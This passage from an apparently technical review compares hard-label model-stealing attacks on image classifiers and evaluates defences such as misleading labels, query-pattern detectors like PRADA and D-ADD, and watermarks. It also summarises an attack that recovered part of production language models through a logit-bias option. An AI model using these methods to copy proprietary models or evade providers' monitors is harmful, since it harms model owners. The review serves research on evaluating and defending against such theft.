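| *Exploring Query Efficient Data Generation Towards Data-Free Model Stealing* | Hard labels | 250,000 | 12.35% accuracy |
| Thesia and Suthar | Hard labels | 100,000 | 85.2% agreement |

The smaller query budget explains much of the drop from 88.10% to 51.28%. With DFME's original settings, one round of training takes 1,792 queries, so 20 million queries allow about 11,000 rounds and 250,000 allow only 140. DFME's generator starts from random weights and learns little in 140 rounds.

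Hard labels make DFME's gradient estimates almost always zero, which can explain a further drop and makes a score of 12.35% believable. The 37.91% is harder to explain. It is 25 points above the QEDG paper's result for the same budget and victim architecture if Zhang and colleagues used hard labels, and 13 points below their own 51.28% if they used probabilities.

The 59.09% needs another explanation, since Nguyen and colleagues gave DFME more queries than the original experiment and the same kind of answers. The scale of the pixel values may be one cause. The generator makes images with values between −1 and 1, and DFME's experiments assume that the victim accepts this range. Nguyen and colleagues deliberately did not rescale the victim's data to match, because a real attacker would rarely know the right range. But under the same conditions, DisGUIDE scored only about six points below its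 published result, while DFME scored 29 points below. The learning rate may also matter. Nguyen and colleagues state a generator learning rate of 0.1, which is 200 times DFME's original setting, and they may have used it for DFME as well.

Results on CIFAR-100 don't rise with the query budget. Zhang and colleagues report 39.12% for DFME after 2 million queries with raw scores, while Nguyen and colleagues report 24.26% after 30 million with probabilities.

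The 85.2% from Thesia and Suthar doesn't fit any of this. They also report 62.3% agreement after 10,000 hard-label queries, which is enough for about six rounds of DFME, or 28 updates of the clone. A network that starts from random weights is very unlikely to learn that much in so few updates. Pretrained weights might explain part of the result, but Thesia and Suthar don't say how they ran DFME without probabilities.

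A new attack's lead over DFME therefore depends heavily on who ran DFME and how. Researchers have more reason to tune their own attack than the baseline. Rosenthal and colleagues ran all the attacks on the same victims for their comparison at small budgets, which removes error from differences between victims but not from uneven tuning.

### Knowing when to stop

Even an attacker who can make all the queries may not end up with the best clone. The accuracy of DisGUIDE's clone fell as low as 51.43% late in one attack. An attacker without real test images can't detect such a drop and has to use the final version.

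To estimate what that attacker can expect, Nguyen and colleagues averaged the clone's accuracy on CIFAR-10 over each quarter of a budget of 10 million hard-label queries, for DisGUIDE and for their own steadier attack, MetaDFME:

| Part of the budget | DisGUIDE | MetaDFME |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter | 41.90% | 54.39% |
| Second quarter | 61.20% | 76.37% |
| Third quarter | 73.40% | 81.52% |
| Last quarter | 80.94% | 82.95% |

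MetaDFME's lead over DisGUIDE is large in the middle of the attack and small at the end. Its final clone led by 3.4 points, but its average lead over the last quarter of the attack was only 2.0 points, so the final clone was evidently a lucky one.

The published confidence intervals make both attacks look steadier than they are, because they describe the average over a quarter rather than the single version an attacker stops on. MetaDFME's interval in the last quarter is ±0.35 points. With a measurement every 200 rounds, each quarter contains about 49 measurements, so this interval implies that a single version typically differed from the average by about 1.2 points. For DisGUIDE, the same calculation gives about 2.6 points, so a drop to 51.43% must be rare.

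More queries can also slightly lower accuracy. On MNIST, MetaDFME's average accuracy fell from 91.25% in the second quarter to 90.41% in the last. An attacker also can't check MetaDFME's own settings, such as the number of trial steps its generator takes per round. Nguyen and colleagues needed test images to find that two steps, the number MetaDFME uses, gave 85.24% on CIFAR-10, while one step gave 81.00%, slightly less than DisGUIDE.

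A clone can match the victim perfectly on generated images and still do badly on photographs, as happened in IDEAL's test with 50 generator steps. An attacker with proxy photographs could set aside a few hundred, have the victim label each one once, and track how often the clone agrees with those labels. This would take only a few hundred queries and would probably reveal a collapse of 20 points, but agreement on flowers and furniture may be a poor guide to smaller differences on cats and trucks.

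### Outside the usual set-up

A few experiments come closer to a real attack. In one, the QEDG researchers uploaded MNIST to a Microsoft Azure service that trains a classifier on a customer's data without disclosing its architecture. They then trained a ResNet-18 to clone that classifier. QEDG needed about 20,000 queries to match the accuracy that an older attack, DFTA, reached with 100,000. Zhang and colleagues had already attacked an MNIST classifier on Azure with IDEAL, and report over 98% accuracy after 10,000 queries, though that count may leave out flipped copies.

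In these tests, the attacks worked through a commercial interface and without knowledge of the architecture, but that doesn't show that anyone can copy a valuable commercial model this way. The task was still to recognise the ten digits in small greyscale images, which is one of the easiest image classification tasks, and in the QEDG test the researchers had supplied the victim's training data.

CaBaGE's hard-label attacker knows the size and format of the images but not the number of classes, so the attack adds outputs to the clones as new labels appear. It also sets the weight of the class-diversity loss to $\lambda = 4/(10+K)$, where $K$ is the number of known classes, so the weight falls from 0.2 with ten known classes to about 0.036 with 100.

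CaBaGE beat DisGUIDE and the corrected IDEAL in all 17 of its small-budget tests, even though both were given the number of classes. Rosenthal and colleagues did not run CaBaGE this way, so it is unclear how much accuracy it loses without that information. Accuracy does fall if the victim never returns a class, because the clone then has no output for that class. If an attack on CIFAR-100 never found ten of the classes, the clone's accuracy could not exceed 90%.

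The clones' absolute accuracy in those tests was often low. With 250,000 queries, CaBaGE's clone of a ResNet-34 reached 26.03% on CIFAR-10, compared with the victim's 93.85%. With 2 million queries, a CaBaGE clone reached 15.36% on the 200 classes of Tiny ImageNet, compared with the victim's 59.28%.

Commercial classifiers may differ from all of these victims in several ways. The "ImageNet" results in this line of work are for a subset of 12 classes, and Zhang and colleagues shrank those photographs from 224 by 224 pixels to 64 by 64. At full size, each has 150,528 values, 49 times as many as a CIFAR-10 image. The benchmark classes are also equally common or nearly so, and Rosenthal and colleagues say it is unknown how well such attacks work on victims trained on unbalanced data. The published accuracies are good evidence that attackers can copy a small classifier from its hard labels, but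 a poor basis for estimating what it would take to copy a large one.

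## Defences when only a label is returned

Nearly all the clone accuracies given so far come from attacks on victims that returned their unaltered output for every query. A provider can make stealing harder by returning less information, returning some wrong answers or watching for suspicious queries. It can also try to prove afterwards that a model is a copy. Many published defences assume that the victim returns probabilities, and some of those do not protect a victim that returns only labels.

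### Withholding the probabilities

Returning only the label is the simplest defence. It defeats attacks that estimate the victim's gradients, and attacks that steer with the clone lose several points of accuracy. Honest users also lose the confidence scores, so a clinic that wants a doctor to check uncertain scans can't tell which scans are uncertain.

Returning only labels gives modest protection. *D-ADD* tested DFMS-HL against undefended victims, using the victim's architecture for the clone, which helps the attack. On CIFAR-10, the clone reached 89.01% accuracy, compared with the victim's 94.27%. On CIFAR-100, it reached 68.71%, compared with 74.53%. Both clones kept more than 90% of their victims' accuracy without access to any probabilities.

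Providers have restricted what their models return after a published attack, though the documented case involves language models. A language model scores each of the tens of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words) that could come next, and it computes these scores from a much shorter list of internal numbers. Anyone who collects enough complete sets of scores can work out the length of that list and recover the model's last layer, up to an unknown linear transformation.

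OpenAI's interface returned probabilities for only the top five tokens, but it let customers add a "logit bias" to a token's score. Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, used this option to push different tokens into the top five until they had all the scores. They recovered the last layer of two small OpenAI models for less than $20. After they reported the attack, OpenAI and Google changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive.

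Hiding the probabilities would not have been enough to stop the attack. A customer who raises a token's score until it becomes the top token learns how far its original score was below the top one. The best label-only version needed 3.7 queries per score, compared with 0.25 when the interface also returned probabilities. ZSDB3KD applies the same principle to image classifiers, but it changes the image instead of the score.

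Removing the logit bias would stop both versions, but honest customers use it to control what a model writes. Carlini and colleagues therefore suggest forbidding only queries that both set a logit bias and request probabilities, which makes the attack about ten times as expensive. OpenAI had restricted another pair of options this way in 2023.

### Altered probabilities with the same top class

Some defences return altered probabilities but keep the top class unchanged, so the classifier stays just as accurate for honest users. Suppose the victim computes (0.70, 0.20, 0.10) and returns (0.40, 0.35, 0.25). A clone trained on the probabilities now gets the wrong targets, but the first class is still the highest, so a clone trained only on the top class gets the same target as before. Such a defence can therefore never protect a model better than returning labels alone.

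*MisGUIDE* (Gurve, Behera and colleagues, 2024) reports results for attacks on ModelGuard, a defence that perturbs the victim's predictions. A naive attack produced a clone with 75.06% accuracy, while a "top-1" attack, which, judging by its name, keeps only the top class, produced one with 83.51%. The attacker did better by discarding the rest of each prediction because the defence had corrupted it.

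Newer work often still assumes that the victim returns probabilities (soft labels). *Model-Guardian* (2025) combines a detector with deceptive predictions, but it assumes such a victim. *Model Privacy* (2025) analyses random label changes for a linear classifier that returns only 0 or 1, but the related defence in its real-world experiments returns soft labels.

### Wrong labels for unusual images

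A provider can mislead a hard-label attacker only by changing the label itself. Changing labels for every customer would ruin the service, so several defences change them only for images that look unlike the victim model's training data.

Adaptive Misinformation, from 2020, trains a detector of unusual images along with the victim. A second model, trained to mislead, supplies the answers for images that the detector flags. MisGUIDE uses a vision transformer, a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches, to turn each query into a list of features $e$. It then measures how far the query lies from the nearest class:

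$$d(e) = \min_c \,(e-\mu_c)^{\top}\,\Sigma_c^{-1}\,(e-\mu_c)$$

Here $\mu_c$ is the average of the features for class $c$ in the training data, and $\Sigma_c$ describes their spread. If the distance exceeds a threshold, MisGUIDE returns a random answer with probability $p$ and the true one otherwise. The published pseudocode makes this choice by drawing a number from a normal distribution, which would randomise half of the answers to suspicious queries even at $p = 0$. The intended distribution was presumably uniform between 0 and 1.

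Gurve and colleagues tested both defences against the hard-label version of DisGUIDE on CIFAR-10, with $p = 0.7$ for MisGUIDE.

| | No defence | Adaptive Misinformation | MisGUIDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone accuracy | 87.5% | 22.6% | 27.3% |
| Victim accuracy on ordinary test images | 95.5% | 77.2% | 91.8% |

Adaptive Misinformation degraded the clone slightly more than MisGUIDE did, but it lowered accuracy for honest users by 18.3 points, compared with 3.7 for MisGUIDE. A fairer comparison would set both defences to the same accuracy loss for honest users. These results conflict with *D-ADD*, which lists Adaptive Misinformation as inapplicable to hard labels.

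MisGUIDE requires the provider to run a vision transformer on every query. The transformer classifies CIFAR-10 images with about 98% accuracy, compared with 95.5% for the victim model it protects, so the provider might prefer to sell the transformer's predictions instead.

Another approach trains an ensemble of diverse models whose predictions differ on unusual images. *D-ADD* lists it as usable with hard labels but tested it only with probabilities, against Knockoff Nets. The ensemble lowered the clone's accuracy from 87.11% to 68.50% on CIFAR-10 and from 49.31% to 41.16% on CIFAR-100.

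These defences may harm honest users more in practice than in these tests, where the "honest" images come from the same collection as the training data. *D-ADD* tests a detector that flags images on which a CIFAR-10 victim has low confidence, with the threshold set to accept 95% of honest queries. The detector wrongly accepted 34.46% of the attacker's CIFAR-100 photographs when the honest images came from CIFAR-10, and 57.80% when the honest images were photographs of the same classes from another dataset, STL-10.

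If attacks are rare, even a good detector can flag more queries from honest customers than from attackers. Suppose one query in 100 comes from an attacker, and a detector flags all of these along with 5% of honest queries. It then flags about five honest queries for every one from an attacker.

### Wrong labels at random

A provider could avoid detection altogether and give every query a wrong label with some probability. The theorem in the QEDG paper about unreliable victims has an older version with explicit constants, in Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2018), *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*. Suppose that an attacker needs $q$ queries to copy a truthful two-class victim with probability at least $1-\delta$. Let $p$ be the highest probability of a wrong answer for any input. If $p$ is below one half, the attacker can succeed with probability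 at least $1-2\delta$ using

$$q' = \frac{8}{(1-2p)^2}\; q \,\ln\frac{q}{\delta}$$

queries. The proof uses the same majority vote over repeated queries. The number of repeats is $q'/q$, and the last column below gives it for $q$ = 1 million and $\delta$ = 1%, where the logarithm is about 18.4.

| Highest error rate $p$ | $8/(1-2p)^2$ | Repeats per query |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 147 |
| 0.25 | 32 | 589 |
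| 0.4 | 200 | 3,684 |

The first row shows that the bound is loose, because queries to a victim that is never wrong don't need repeating. A sharper standard inequality replaces the 8 with a 2, which gives the 230 repeats mentioned earlier for a single query at a 40% error rate. Attackers can also do better than simple repetition. For a linear classifier of digits with 64 inputs, Chandrasekaran and colleagues needed 900 queries without errors and 36,546, about 41 times as many, at a 40% error rate. The formula allows for roughly 2,300 times as many.

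Sanyal and colleagues cite the bound when they discuss DFMS-HL's query budget, although $q$ is unknown for deep networks.

The bound doesn't cover a defence that always gives the same image the same wrong label, because $p$ is then 1. Redefining $p$ as the chance that the provider's secret rule mislabels a given image doesn't help, because the answers to repeated queries are then no longer independent.

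Errors that stay the same when a query is repeated are not necessarily a good defence, because an attacker can also learn from different images that should have the same label. Chandrasekaran and colleagues cite an algorithm that learns a linear classifier from a stream of new inputs, even when each label has a chance of being wrong, up to some limit below one half. The algorithm needs more labels as that limit rises, but no repeated queries.

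With more than two classes, the victim can return wrong labels more than half the time and still return the right label more often than any other. If MisGUIDE flags an image and spreads its random answers evenly over ten classes, it returns the victim's label 37% of the time and each other label 7% of the time. Its pseudocode draws a new random answer for every query, so the theorem's reasoning applies. DisGUIDE's low accuracy against MisGUIDE therefore shows that the defence works against an attack that treats every answer as correct, but it is weaker evidence about an attack designed for unreliable answers.

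Errors can also depend on the image. Chandrasekaran and colleagues tested a defence that answers each query with a slightly different linear classifier. These classifiers agree far from the decision boundary but often disagree near it, where the error rate approaches one half and the bound becomes infinite. The defence stopped the best algorithms that choose their queries actively, but a simpler algorithm that averages the answers to random inputs still worked. The defence may also hinder attacks that look for images near the boundary, such as DFHL-RS.

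Small amounts of label noise have done little to prevent model stealing in experiments. *Attackers Can Do Better* (2025) tested two defences that changed about 1% of the labels returned by CIFAR-10 victims, and the clones usually lost no more than 1% of their performance. *On Stealing Graph Neural Network Models* (2025) describes label-only attacks on classifiers for network data, such as links between people, as hard to stop even when the victim changes 10% of its answers, including answers to honest users.

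### Patterns across queries

A series of queries may reveal an attack even when each image looks innocent. PRADA, a detector from 2019, measures the distances between the queries that one customer sends. It assumes that for honest customers these distances roughly follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), and raises an alert when they don't. This method is suited to detecting attacks that start from a few real images and alter them repeatedly, as Papernot and colleagues did.

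PRADA is much less effective against attacks that use varied natural photographs. *D-ADD* tested it with the threshold set to accept 95% of honest CIFAR-10 queries, and it accepted 95.52% of the attacker's CIFAR-100 photographs, which is no better than chance.

D-ADD itself compares a customer's last 16 or 32 queries with the victim's training data. It groups them by predicted class and adds up the distances between the two sets of features:

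$$\text{score} = \sum_c \frac{n_c}{N}\, d_c$$

Here $N$ is the number of recent queries, $n_c$ is the number that the victim assigns to class $c$, and $d_c$ is a distance between the features of those $n_c$ queries and the features of that class in the training data. If the score is too high, D-ADD returns a random label. With 16 queries and ten classes, most of the class groups contain only one or two images. The method's strength therefore probably comes more from averaging over several queries than from comparing whole distributions. Averaging reduces the effect of an occasional unusual image from an honest user. In the CIFAR-10 test that PRADA failed, D-ADD's detector accepted only 0.03% of the attacker's photographs.

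*D-ADD* also tests the defence against DFMS-HL. The table includes MeCo, a 2023 defence that randomly alters the input image. Flowers-17 contains photographs of 17 kinds of flower.

| Victim's dataset | Victim accuracy | Victim accuracy with D-ADD | Clone, no defence | Clone, MeCo | Clone, D-ADD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.25% | 98.97% | 97.95% | 98.39% | 12.72% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 90.51% | 90.51% | 73.78% | 74.51% | 10.95% |
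| CIFAR-10 | 94.27% | 94.27% | 89.01% | 80.51% | 10.24% |
| CIFAR-100 | 74.53% | 74.16% | 68.71% | 65.85% | 2.85% |
| Flowers-17 | 88.75% | 88.75% | 67.05% | 60.48% | 5.61% |

D-ADD reduced every clone to roughly the level of guessing, and the victim lost at most 0.37 points. The paper's text puts the worst loss below 0.1%, which doesn't match its table. It also states that DFMS-HL evades MeCo perfectly, although MeCo cost the clone 8.5 points on CIFAR-10.

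This is the strongest published result here against DFMS-HL, but it depends on favourable conditions. The honest images again come from the same collections as the training data. When the honest queries were STL-10 photographs, the detector still accepted no more than 5.69% of the attacker's images. D-ADD also needs to know which queries come from the same customer, and its researchers acknowledge that an attacker with many accounts could weaken it.

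Thesia and Suthar proposed another defence along with their DiMEx attack. Their Hybrid Stateful Ensemble first compares the victim's answer with those of several smaller models, each trained on part of the data, and flags an image if too few of them agree. It then checks whether a customer's successive queries move in a consistent direction through the victim's feature space, as they might during a search.

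| Defence on CIFAR-10 | Attack success | Loss of accuracy for honest users | Time per query |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 84.9% | – | 12.4 ms |
| PRADA | 61.2% | 2.1% | 45.1 ms |
| Agreement check only | 55.4% | 0.8% | 13.8 ms |
| Drift check only | 41.2% | 0.5% | 12.9 ms |
| Both checks | 21.6% | 1.4% | 14.2 ms |

The paper never defines "attack success". If the 21.6% is the clone's agreement with the victim, the defence makes the clone nearly useless. If it is the share of queries that get past the defence, an attacker who sends 100,000 queries still gets 21,600 correct labels. The 84.9% matches the figure for BESA, another attack in the same comparison, rather than DiMEx's agreement after 100,000 hard-label queries, which was 83.1%.

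The reasoning behind the drift check also has a gap. Thesia and Suthar measure drift as the cosine between consecutive steps through feature space, and expect about 0 from honest customers because they treat those customers' queries as independent. But independent queries should give about −0.5, because a jump away from the average is usually followed by a jump back. DiMEx's batches of similar pictures should also give about −0.5 within each batch, since the pictures vary independently around one point, so it is unclear what signal the check detects. By contrast, an honest customer who sends successive frames of a video might show real drift.

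Natural-looking queries are a more general problem for detectors that flag unusual images. *Attackers Can Do Better* argues that a monitor shouldn't flag pictures that fit the victim's task, because honest customers send the same kind. Text-to-image models make these pictures easy to produce for common subjects. Detection probably works better for specialised classifiers, because text-to-image models are bad at imitating the images those classifiers handle.

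### Watermarks and ownership tests

A provider that can't prevent theft may still be able to recognise a stolen model by its watermark, which is unusual behaviour that the provider deliberately trained into the original. For example, the provider might train a classifier to answer "ship" whenever a certain pattern appears in the corner of a picture. If a competitor's classifier does the same, that is evidence of copying.

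A watermark can reach the clone only through the victim's answers. If none of the attacker's images resemble the watermark pattern, the returned labels hold almost no information about it. Probabilities might still carry faint traces, as they did for the missing 3s in Hinton and colleagues' experiment. Hard labels would lose most of these traces, so ordinary watermarks are probably less likely to survive a hard-label attack.

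Thesia and Suthar write that extraction often removes fragile watermarks. Newer methods, including "entangled watermarks" and DeepTracer (2025), tie the watermark's hidden behaviour to the model's main task, so a model that copies the task should also copy the watermark. This gives the watermark a better chance of surviving extraction from hard labels, but Thesia and Suthar report no measurements of its survival in that setting.

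Other ownership tests plant nothing and look for similarities that independent models would be unlikely to share, such as the same mistakes. *Attackers Can Do Better* measured this overlap for clones trained on hard labels for 45,000 of their victims' CIFAR-10 training images. The clones repeated 95% to 98% of the victims' correct answers but only 21% to 51% of the wrong ones. The 21% came from a pretrained clone of a victim trained from scratch, so the strength of the evidence depends partly on how the attacker trains the clone.

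That victim got 639 of 10,000 test images wrong, and the clone repeated about 135 of those mistakes. Independently trained classifiers would also make some of the same mistakes, because some pictures are hard for any network, so the owner needs several of them for comparison. The test would be even weaker for a clone that learned mostly from a text-to-image model.

Neither kind of test prevents the theft, and both require access to the suspected model. An owner may get that access if a thief sells the clone as a competing service, but probably not if the thief uses it privately to avoid fees or to build adversarial examples.
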